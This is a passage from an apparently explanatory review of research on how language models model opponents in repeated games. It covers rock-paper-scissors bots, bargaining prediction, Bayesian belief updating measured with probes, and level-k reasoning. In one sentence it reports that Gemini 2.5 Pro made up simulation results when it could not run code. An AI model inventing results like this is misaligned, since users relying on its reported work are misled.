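This second component may also explain the models' lead against the bots that react to the last result. The payoff table can directly represent a rule that depends on who won because it uses both players' moves, whereas the nine- and 27-number tallies contain only the opponent's. Unlike the human program, the language models' programs also update the table for moves they did not play. After losing with rock to paper, for example, they raise the value of scissors as well as lowering the value of rock. Each round therefore provides information about all three moves, and the table ends up with much the same information as a forecast of the opponent.

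Wang and colleagues checked the candidate programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the programs that fitted well included a model of the opponent, and nearly all the candidates learned the values of moves. The evidence is therefore stronger for learning the values of moves than for modeling the opponent.

### Finding the rule and using it

Cross and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4o, against the seven non-adaptive bots and examined separately the steps a player has to get right. When GPT-4o simply named a move, it did no better than chance against all but one of the bots. Instructions to reason step by step about the history did not fix this, and its win rates against the four simplest bots ranged from 14 to 50 per cent. The lowest rate is far below the one third expected by chance, so the model was acting on consistently wrong forecasts.

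The researchers then put GPT-4o inside a program called Hypothetical Minds, which makes the model test its guesses. The model describes the opponent's rule in words, such as "the opponent counters my previous move". The program keeps the best five descriptions and has the model predict the opponent's next move from each one. A description gains value when its prediction is right and loses value when it is wrong. Once a description has predicted well enough, the model relies on it until its predictions start to fail. This resembles Bayesian learning over a short list of rules, although recent rounds count for more than earlier ones.

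| What the bot's next move depends on | People | GPT-4o testing its guesses | Gemini 2.5 models and GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier move (four bots) | 57.9–66.5% | 74–77%, but below chance against the copying bot | Above people overall |
| The last result (two bots) | 41.3% and 39.7% | Modestly above chance | Clearly above people |
| The last result and its own previous step (one bot) | 34.1% | About chance | About chance |

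When given a correct description of a bot's rule, GPT-4o won more than 80 per cent of rounds against six of the seven bots. It could therefore use most of the rules, and its main difficulty was thinking of them. In Bayesian terms, its belief was misspecified. Generating more guesses of the same kind did not help, and the model improved only when the researchers changed the kinds of rule it considered.

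Results against the copying bot depended heavily on the model. People beat it easily, but GPT-4o often wrongly concluded that the bot was playing the move that beats the player's last one, and lost. The same program won well above chance when it used Llama 3 instead of GPT-4o. Each condition had only three runs, so small differences between win rates mean little.

### Gains and losses without learning

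The results against two other bots are more confusing. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six language models and a group of people at rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. One bot repeats its move after a win and steps forward after a loss. The other steps backward after a win and repeats its move after a loss. The table gives the player's wins minus the bot's, averaged over matches.

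| Player | Reasons before answering | Bot that repeats after a win | Bot that repeats after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | No | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | No | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| o1 | Yes | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | +7.0 | −20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | Yes | +6.0 | +0.7 |

The second bot repeats its move after it loses, so a player who has just won only has to repeat their own move to win again. Zheng and colleagues note that people often do this anyway. People beat this bot comfortably, but five of the six language models lost to it.

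Always playing the move that beats the opponent's last one could produce such losses. Suppose the bot wins with rock and then steps backward to scissors. The player chooses paper to beat rock, so it loses again. The bot then steps backward to paper, and the player chooses rock to beat scissors, which loses too. Against the other bot, which repeats its move after a win, the same habit wins the round after every loss. A player with this habit could therefore gain against one bot and lose to the other without learning anything about either. Win totals alone cannot show whether DeepSeek-R1 played this way, but a player that was tracking its opponent should have changed its play.

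The individual figures are also uncertain. Every average is a multiple of one third, which suggests that each model played each bot about three times. DeepSeek-R1 alone accounts for about half of the language models' average loss to the second bot.

In the prisoner's dilemma, too, a player can score well without predicting anything, by always defecting. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B over sixteen rounds. Against a bot that alternates between defecting and cooperating, most scored from the mid-50s to the low 60s, which the researchers attribute to recognising the pattern. With their payoffs, however, a player that defected every round without looking at the history would have done at least as well, earning 2 points in each of eight rounds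 and 6 in each of the other eight, for a total of 64.

Georgousis and colleagues also measure "opponent comprehension" as the first round after which a player earns at least as much as its opponent in 90 per cent of the remaining rounds. Meeting this standard early is not evidence that a model has inferred anything, because a player that always defects never earns less than its opponent and so meets it from round one.

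### Near-human accuracy that did not improve

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave several open and closed models records of people playing games and asked them to predict what a player would do. The best models were nearly as accurate as humans, but their accuracy did not improve over the rounds, and they failed to recognise statistical patterns in the player's choices.

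The design of the main task, the Social Prediction Game, helps explain how both results can be true. Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* describes it as a two-by-two grid of outcomes. Two of the four pay the same in every trial, and the other two vary. Their values determine whether the player faces a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, a snowdrift game or a harmony game. These games differ in how much they reward cooperation and how risky it is.

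Someone who expects people to choose the more rewarding or safer option can therefore make a fair guess from the payoffs in the first trial, before knowing anything about this player. Learning about the player means working out what drives their choices, such as greed or a dislike of risk, and applying that to the next set of payoffs. A tally of past moves is of limited use because the game keeps changing. We would expect the flat accuracy that Shrestha and colleagues found if the models predicted people in general and did not learn about the individual.

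The test used the inspection game, in which a worker decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. People can apply what they have learned about someone's motives to a new game. The language models did not recognise the motives of a player they had already observed, and so could not use them in the new setting.

### Forecasting an unfamiliar bargainer

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) did find that predictions improved with experience of a particular agent. A predictor received the records of *K* earlier games played by an unfamiliar agent, with *K* ranging from 0 to 16, and then forecast the agent's decisions in other games. The predictor only observed these games, so its own play could not affect the results.

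The 91 unfamiliar agents came from a student competition in December 2025. All were built on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite, but they had different prompts, control code and fallback rules. In the bargaining games, two agents took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value with delay. In the negotiation games, a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers. The agents also sent each other messages. The predictor saw the messages and offers, but not the agents' code or private values.

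One task was to forecast whether the agent would accept an offer, scored by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to an offer the agent accepted than to one it rejected. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The other task was to forecast the agent's next offer, scored by *R*². A perfect forecast scores 1, always predicting the average offer scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

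The most direct method put the earlier games in a prompt and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a prediction. The researchers compared this with predictors that represent each decision as a row in a table. Those predictors learned from the decisions of thirteen other language-model agents as well as from the *K* games. The strongest version added the activations of a small language model given the game so far. It used only the activations, much as a probe does, and not the small model's own prediction.

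The results for the negotiation games were as follows.

| Earlier games seen (*K*) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject: Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly (AUC) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Accept or reject: best table-based predictor (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Next offer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly (*R*²) | −8.0 | −3.2 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

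Gemini 2.5 Flash started at chance and improved considerably, so it did use the earlier games. But even with sixteen of them, it ranked offers less well than the table-based predictor did with none. Information about how other agents usually negotiate helped prediction more than sixteen games with this one. The gap was wider for predicting the next offer, where a table-based predictor without the added activations reached an *R*² of 0.86 at sixteen games, compared with 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

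In bargaining, experience with the particular agent mattered more. The AUC of the table-based predictors with activations rose from about 0.66 with no earlier games to between 0.81 and 0.83 with sixteen. With sixteen games, the version without activations scored 0.79 and direct prompting scored 0.77. When Shapira and colleagues removed the label identifying which rows came from the same agent, the best bargaining score fell from 0.83 to 0.78, so part of the improvement came from learning about the individual agent. Removing the label had almost no effect in negotiation.

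Even with sixteen games, direct prompting predicted bargaining offers less accurately than always guessing the average offer would have (*R*² = −0.3). With the same number of games, the best table-based predictor was typically off by $473 on a $10,000 split.

### Why the results disagree

Newer models account for some of the difference. The cleanest comparison is on the seven non-adaptive bots, where GPT-4o and GPT 5.1 faced the same rules. GPT-4o without a supporting program mostly performed at chance, while GPT 5.1 did better than people. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier ten-round experiment in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played no better than random, and GPT-4 did somewhat better but worse than people. Age doesn't explain all of the difference, since GPT OSS 120B came out in 2025, like GPT 5.1, and its play got worse during the match.

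The newer models also reason before they answer, so reasoning could explain their improvement. The evidence is mixed. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the three reasoning models led the bot that repeats after a win by an average of 6.1 wins, compared with 2.9 for the other three models. But they trailed the bot that repeats after a loss by an average of 8.6 wins, compared with 4.3 for the others. GPT-4o gained little from reasoning step by step, but a lot from testing its guesses against later moves. None of these experiments ran the same frontier model against the seven bots with and without reasoning, so they cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of using a newer model.

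Longer matches help only if the player considers the right kind of rule. Suppose a player starts with a thousand equally likely rules, one of which is the bot's, and the bot follows its rule 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly between the other two moves. Each time the bot follows its rule and a wrong rule predicts a different move, the true rule becomes 18 times as likely relative to the wrong one (0.90 ÷ 0.05). If each wrong rule agrees with the true one a third of the time, the player can usually be almost certain of the true rule after about twenty rounds, so 300 are more than enough. A player that still predicts no better than chance after 300 rounds has probably left out the true rule or is failing to use the results of past rounds.

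The complexity of a bot's rule has the most consistent effect. People, older language models and newer ones all do worse when the bot's next move depends on more of the history. Even so, a bot's rule is directly visible in the record because it links one move to the next. The models that Shrestha and colleagues tested may have learned so little because they had to infer a person's greed or caution, which shows up only in how choices vary with the payoffs. This explanation remains untested, since their experiment used different models and tasks from the others.

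Finally, even within one experiment, higher earnings do not always come with accurate predictions. Sohail and colleagues had language models play the worker in a 150-round inspection game, against an algorithm that played the employer and adapted to them. In one condition, the models had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. This raised DeepSeek's average payoff from 0.36 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more, though it predicted worse than chance. Only GPT-4.1 both earned more and predicted better than chance. Without the instruction to predict, DeepSeek had shirked in almost every round, so it may have earned more simply by becoming less predictable.

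The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so the results do not show how well the frontier models of late 2026 infer a fixed rule. GPT 5.1 did better than GPT-4o, which gives some reason to expect the newer models to improve further. The most complex of the seven non-adaptive bots would be a useful test for them, because every player so far has stayed near chance against it.

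## Whether models revise beliefs as Bayes' rule requires

The rock-paper-scissors players in the last section had to think of the opponent's rule before they could learn it. In a simpler test, the model is given a list of possible opponents and only has to weigh the evidence. The opening section used an example of this, in which each move added a fixed amount to the log-odds between two known types. Sobotka and colleagues gave this task to three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The results are clearest for Llama 3.1 70B. Its early updates were close to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but its later ones were too small. Part of that decline may come from how the researchers measured the updates.

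### Scoring an update

The measure is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), which Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* For an opponent that is either type A or type B, it compares two numbers after each move:

- the observed change, ln(*b*ₜ ÷ (1 − *b*ₜ)) − ln(*b*ₜ₋₁ ÷ (1 − *b*ₜ₋₁)), where *b*ₜ is the model's probability of type A after round *t*
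- the prescribed change, ln(*P*(move | A) ÷ *P*(move | B))

The BCC is the correlation between the observed and prescribed changes. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the BCC for two invented models responding to the three moves in the opening section. One model always moves its log-odds half as far as it should. The other updates correctly on the first move but does not update on the other two.

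| Opponent's move | Prescribed change | Model that moves half as far | Model that ignores later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.98 | +0.49 | +0.98 |
| Cooperate | +0.98 | +0.49 | 0 |
| Defect | −1.25 | −0.63 | 0 |
| **BCC** | | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Slope** | | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The first model gets a perfect BCC because a correlation does not measure the size of the changes. The error shows up in the slope of the line that best fits observed against prescribed changes, which is 1 for a perfect Bayesian. Sobotka and colleagues report both figures for each round, calculated across hundreds of games, which shows how the quality of updating changes during a match.

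Imran and colleagues measure the correlation between the change in belief that Bayes' rule prescribes and the change the model shows. They calculate the prescribed change from the model's own probabilities. For example, they compare the probability a model gives the phrase "social observers" as the reading taste of someone who prefers Jane Austen with the probability it gives for someone who prefers Shakespeare. They then check whether reading that phrase shifts the model towards Austen by the prescribed amount. They chose a correlation over an error score because a model that gave every word the same probability would have prescribed and observed changes of zero, and so no error.

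The tested models had up to 14 billion parameters and no training as chatbots. Larger models had a higher BCC, up to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, but every model updated its beliefs too little. In the smallest and largest models of the five families, the slope was between 0.30 and 0.48, so their beliefs moved less than half as far as their own probabilities implied.

### What the probes found

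Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their main game, each player has two actions, the payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10, and the opponent chooses each action with a fixed probability, regardless of earlier rounds. They also used a three-player poker game with twenty cards, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player tries to hide that they don't know the secret word.

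In four of five tasks, the probes recovered hidden facts about the game more accurately than the models' own reports did: the opponent's action probabilities, the equilibrium of an unfamiliar payoff table, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe. The probes had the advantage of learning from games with the right answers attached, about 2,600 per probe in the two-action games, while the models answered without such practice.

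To make the inference harder, the researchers told the model that its opponent was one of two types and varied what the model had to work out to tell the types apart.

| Steps | What the prompt gives for each type | Example: probability of action A | Accuracy in identifying the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Its action probabilities | 0.28 or 0.63 | Above 0.75 for the larger models |
| Two | Separate probabilities for "blue" and "red" rounds | 0.5 blue and 0.82 red, or 0.8 blue and 0.05 red | Below 0.65 |
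| Three | Its payoff table, from which the model must derive the equilibrium | About 0.5 or 0.7 | No better, and sometimes near chance (0.5) |

The open-weight models did worse with two steps than with one, apparently because they failed to combine the evidence they had. Weaker evidence does not explain the drop. In the two-step example, action A in a red round is 16 times as likely from the first type as from the second, while no single move in the one-step example favours either type by more than 2.3 to 1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, did better with two steps than with one, while GPT-5.4 mini, which did not, did worse. With three steps, the types may be harder to separate even for a perfect Bayesian. In the three-step example, their probabilities are only 0.2 apart.

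Sobotka and colleagues also trained probes to recover each of the opponent's past moves from Llama 3.1 70B's activations in round 15. The first and latest moves were the easiest to decode, and those in the middle were the hardest. They suggest that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end of a match and cheating in between. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a move can be easy to decode without having more influence on the model's belief. To measure that influence, researchers would have to reorder the same moves and see whether the belief changed.

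The BCC fell as the match went on. In the early rounds, the probes' readings were much more coherent than the models' reports, but by round 10 the readings' BCC was less than half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, the BCC halved by the third turn. For Llama 3.1 70B in the two-action games, the slope started near 1 and then fell below it, so the model mostly revised its beliefs in the right direction but by too little. The BCC also fell when the researchers rewrote the game as a choice between business strategies.

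The poker and Chameleon figures are harder to interpret than those for the two-action games, where the prompt states how each type behaves, so every player can calculate the prescribed change. In poker and Chameleon, the prescribed change is calculated from the acting model's own probabilities for each possible card or identity. Players can't see these probabilities, so a player that reasons perfectly could still miss the prescribed change because it has a slightly wrong idea of how its opponents play.

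### From beliefs to moves

Accurate beliefs had only a limited effect on play. When Sobotka and colleagues steered the models' activations towards a different opponent strategy, the models' choices moved closer to those they would make against that opponent in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to the probe's reading of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model's own play.

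Some of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. Llama 3.1 70B often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, they found that the preference followed the letter, not the first option. The bias mostly disappeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model can also play well without a readable belief about the opponent's type. In a version of the three-step task, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response to the true type 94 per cent of the time, although the type was harder to decode than in the easier tasks. The model may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs.

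### Did the updates really shrink?

The BCC uses log-odds. Against a memoryless opponent, a given move should change the log-odds by the same amount in round 10 as in round 1, even though later moves often change the probability less. A falling slope therefore departs from Bayes' rule, provided that the measured log-odds are the model's own.

A probe's readings can saturate, so they may not show whether a model revises its beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the opponent is type A from the opening section, which cooperates with probability 0.8, and the alternative is type B, which cooperates with probability 0.3. The log-odds rise by about 0.53 a round on average, so after ten rounds they are around 5.3, a probability of 0.995. One more cooperation should raise this to 0.998. A probe that reads 0.995 both times is wrong by only 0.003, but the BCC scores this as a complete failure to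 update. The probe's log-odds are a weighted sum of activations, and we have no reason to expect that sum to keep growing by the right amount every round.

Saturation would lower both the slope and the correlation as more games approached certainty. If the BCC remained low when recalculated using only games in which the evidence was still balanced at round 10, saturation could not be the main cause. Sobotka and colleagues do not report this check. They did try a more flexible probe to measure accuracy in the multi-step tasks, but not to measure coherence over time.

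Some evidence suggests that saturation does not fully explain the low slopes. Imran and colleagues found slopes below one half after a single piece of evidence, before certainty could build up. However, their models were smaller, and they suspect that the low slopes were related to how improbable their evidence phrases were.

Updates could also shrink if a model tracked the share of rounds in which the opponent cooperated but not the number of rounds. If an opponent has cooperated once in two rounds, another cooperation raises the share from 0.50 to 0.67. If it has cooperated six times in nine, another raises the share only from 0.67 to 0.70, a fifth as much. Such a model would usually favour the right type, but it would be exactly as confident after seven cooperations in ten rounds as after seventy in a hundred. This would violate Bayes' rule in a different way from forgetting the early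 rounds or ignoring the late ones. The published results are not enough to distinguish these three failures.

The models' own reports are also an imperfect measure of their beliefs. In poker, the researchers asked the model which card its opponent was most likely to hold and treated the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers as its belief. Like next-move forecasts, these probabilities can look far too confident even if the underlying belief is right.

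Each update also compares answers to two separate prompts. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that using separate prompts is enough to make models less consistent. They asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 90 or at least 95 per cent with critics. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke basic laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and law tested. When they asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3 per cent for Gemma 4 31B.

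### What reasoning changes

The open-weight models were instructed to answer with only a single letter, and the probes read their activations before they had written anything. The results therefore describe what a model can compute in one pass through its prompt, whereas most agents now write a reasoning trace before answering.

Filbry and colleagues tested how reasoning affects the way models update probabilities. In their main task, the model must identify which of eight invented proteins it is studying. The prompt gives the starting probability of each protein, the chance of every experimental result and the results so far, and the model must give the updated probabilities. This is the two-type task with more types and more complicated evidence. Five open-weight models did it badly without reasoning. Three of them also have a reasoning mode, and with it they gave almost exactly the right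 probabilities throughout the six experiments. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic.

A harder version has no simple formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the necessary method, but made up the results when it had no way to run code. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the reference answer, which the researchers had also estimated by simulation.

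Sobotka and colleagues found a smaller benefit. The BCC of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still fell, though more slowly than that of GPT-5.4 mini. Their matches contained more evidence than the protein task, so stated probabilities had more time to approach 0 or 1. Reasoning can also introduce errors, such as settling on one type of opponent too early. Still, recent models can apply Bayes' rule well when the types are known and they have time to calculate. The small late updates of Llama 3.1 70B are not good evidence about how an agent that reasons would behave.

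### Beliefs about hidden cards

Poker is a harder test because each player has to estimate the other's cards from their bets. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker. They compared each belief with two calculations, one using only the cards the model could see and the other also using the opponent's actions.

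The model's beliefs were closer to the odds based on the cards alone than to the odds that also included the opponent's actions. The difference was statistically clear but small, at 0.014 on a scale where identical distributions score 0 and completely different ones score about 1. Other errors were much larger. The model gave the weakest group of hands a probability of 17 per cent, when the correct figure was 66 per cent, and its updates had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones.

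The updates were also three to six times too large. This is compatible with the finding that the same model updates too little, because very little of the movement in its stated beliefs followed the evidence. A slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so if "three to six times" describes the spread of the updates, the slope here was only about 0.2 to 0.4.

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, found a similar weakness in three smaller models, of 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker, and at every decision stated a belief about the opponent's hidden cards or position. Without memory of earlier hands, their beliefs closed only 16 to 29 per cent of the gap between a uniform guess and the correct answer. The correct answer assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium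 strategy, but only one of the four opponents did, so some of the error could come from the models expecting the opponent to play differently.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

These experiments bear on a wider debate about what models do when they learn from a prompt. The debate also matters for the theory of repeated games, because the convergence proof for language-model agents mentioned earlier assumes that the agents learn in a roughly Bayesian way.

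The argument that language models are Bayesian starts from their training. If every training text comes from one of many hidden sources, the best possible predictor of the next word weights each source's prediction by how likely that source is given the text so far, just as the opening section's forecast weighted the two types of opponent. In 2022, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind for text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unseen states. The proof assumes that the prompt contains enough information to tell the sources apart. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not show that models treat every natural-language prompt this way.

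*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's prediction error into two parts: the uncertainty that even a perfect Bayesian would have, which shrinks as the prompt grows, and the gap between the model and that perfect Bayesian. Despite the title, the size of this gap in any actual model has to be measured by experiment.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Imagined data cannot change the learner's forecast on average, because it contains no new information. Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten, and the learner began with every bias equally likely. Its forecast of heads is 8/12. If it imagines another flip, the forecast becomes 9/13 after heads and 8/13 after tails. The average of these two forecasts,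 weighted by how likely each outcome is, is exactly 8/12.

Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a record of 50 coin flips and had them continue it. Over 25 more flips, most models behaved roughly as a Bayesian would, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100, more of them drifted from Bayesian behaviour. Most also failed a version that used random numbers instead of coin flips. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They acknowledge that the long sequences are a severe test because small errors build up. A model that goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps has a 63 per cent chance of going wrong at least once in 100. This kind of drift matters less for an agent in a repeated game, because each new observation comes from its opponent.

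Later work found more Bayesian behaviour. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, concluded that models mostly update correctly but start from poor initial beliefs. The flips that models observed also influenced them more than explicit statements about the coin's bias. An agent with the same tendency would soon rely more on its opponent's past moves than on a description of the opponent in its instructions.

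*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that models behave like Bayesians when their answers are averaged over different orders of the same evidence, but not necessarily for any one order. This helps reconcile the evidence for and against Bayesian updating. But a player in a repeated game sees each match in only one order, so its beliefs may still depart from Bayes' rule.

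Training can bring a model's recommendations closer to those of a perfect Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. Over five rounds, the model sees which of three flights the user prefers and has to infer what the user cares about. The original model agreed with the Bayesian's recommendation about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. A version trained on the user's true choices agreed 69 per cent of the time. A version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong but always the best guess from the available evidence, agreed 84 per cent of the time.

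Probes could recover roughly correct beliefs from both trained versions but not from the original. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either trained version. A small model can therefore learn nearly Bayesian updating within one task. But it had to be trained for that task, and the user, like a memoryless opponent, had fixed preferences and did not react to the model.

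### Conditions that repeated games break

The coin-flip tests assume that the order of observations carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability. A memoryless opponent meets this condition, so the order of play cannot justify the weak updates that Sobotka and colleagues found. Tit-for-tat, like most interesting opponents, does not meet it. If an agent cooperates, defects, then cooperates twice, tit-for-tat plays cooperate, cooperate, defect, cooperate. Moving the third round to the front would rule out tit-for-tat, because it never opens with a defection. A perfect Bayesian must therefore take order into account, so order effects that count as errors with coins may be correct in a game.

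For tit-for-tat, recording each of the opponent's moves together with the agent's previous move restores exchangeability. After the opening round, the order of these pairs doesn't matter. This works for any opponent that reacts only to the last round, but not for one that is itself learning, because its next move may depend on the whole history, and no history occurs twice in a match.

Repeated games also differ from coin-flip tests because the agent produces part of the record itself. Its moves influence the opponent's, but they aren't direct evidence of the opponent's type, because the agent chose them. A model trained to continue text may not distinguish its own moves from evidence about the opponent. After defecting several times, it might predict more defection simply because the record already contains so much, regardless of the evidence about the opponent. Coin-flip tests cannot detect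 this mistake because the flips don't depend on what the predictor does.

Repeated games can also violate the 2022 proof's requirement that the prompt let the predictor distinguish the sources. If an agent defects in every round, tit-for-tat and grim trigger make the same moves against it, so the agent could not tell which one it faces even if it updated perfectly on the record.

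## How many levels of reasoning about each other models perform

An agent that faces another learner has to predict a player who is also trying to predict it. Economists describe this kind of reasoning in levels. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and follows a simple habit. A level-1 player assumes the others are at level 0 and best-responds to them, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

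When the prompt states the opponent's level of reasoning, some models from 2026 can follow this chain for about ten steps. It is harder to tell whether they find the right depth on their own or change it during a match. Most experiments score a model's moves against those that theory prescribes for idealised players, which can be bad moves against its actual opponents.

### The guessing game

The usual test is a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Economists call it the beauty contest because in 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to newspaper competitions in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes the passage.

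Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A naive player guesses 50, the middle of the range. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The guesses shrink towards 0, the only Nash equilibrium, but 0 is a poor guess against people, whose first guesses average about 37. That makes the winning number about 24, close to the level-2 guess.

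Cognitive hierarchy theory changes one assumption, so that a player at level *k* thinks the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. The proportions usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average level. If that average is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. It expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player guesses 23.9, so extra levels change the guess less than in the simpler theory.

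*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that two early chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50 in a three-player version of this game, which shows no reasoning about the other players. Later models guess much lower, but a low guess is weak evidence of deep reasoning.

### Why a guess does not reveal its depth

In the two-player version of the game, where the target is two-thirds of the average guess, the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 60, the average is 40 and the target is 26.7, which is closer to 20. A guess of 0 therefore cannot lose, and a player can see this without reasoning about the other player. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Claude 3.5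 models on this version. None ever chose 0, although 10 per cent of students and 36 per cent of professionals had done so in an earlier experiment.

GPT-4o's average guess was 11.2, which the formula above converts to level 3.7, but its written reasoning contained only 2.3 levels on average. Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data mostly covers games with more players, where 0 is not an obvious answer. If so, GPT-4o's low guesses may come more from training data about those games than from reasoning about its opponent.

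In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024. Some of these models' guesses are even harder to interpret. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 with its weights compressed to four bits and 44.5 with eight. The formula puts these guesses at levels 9.9 and 0.3, but heavier compression can hardly have added nine levels of reasoning.

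The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. That is less than one level of reasoning if levels are counted down from 50, but it also equals 100 × (2/3)². A player could reach it with a step of reasoning about the others, by noticing that the target can never exceed 66.7, and then that it cannot exceed 44.4 if everyone else has noticed this too.

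Teo concludes that reasoning depth rises with model size up to 14 billion parameters. At the middle temperatures, the guesses are in the expected order for four of the six sizes, but not for the 3B and 32B models. The reported *p*-value of 0.042 excludes those two models and is the chance that the other four would be in the right order by luck.

### Games in which each level has its own move

Some games cannot distinguish the levels because players at different levels make the same move. Suppose two players each claim some of ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player claims the other three, and a level-2 player claims seven, just like level 0. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found this flaw in a negotiation game that earlier researchers had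 used to measure depth of reasoning. They therefore require every level tested to have a different move, and they built four games that come close to meeting this condition for ten levels.

| Game | Rules | Moves at levels 0, 1, 2, … |
|---|---|---|
| Money request | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for asking 1 less | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12; both players pay their bids | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
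| Demand game | Demand 1 to 20 from a pot of 20; if the demands exceed 20, only the lower one is paid, at 80 per cent | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
| Ring of five players | Ask for 1 to 20, plus 10 for asking exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, or 3 for asking exactly 7 more than the right one | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

In the first three games, a model could work out one step and then keep adding or subtracting the same amount. This shortcut fails in the ring game. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to ask for 11, and does best by asking for 18, which earns 21. Subtracting 3 again and asking for 8 would earn 18 with the larger bonus, while asking for 20 would earn 20 with no bonus. A model that kept subtracting 3 would be wrong from level 4 onwards, so it would be right at only three of the nine depths scored.

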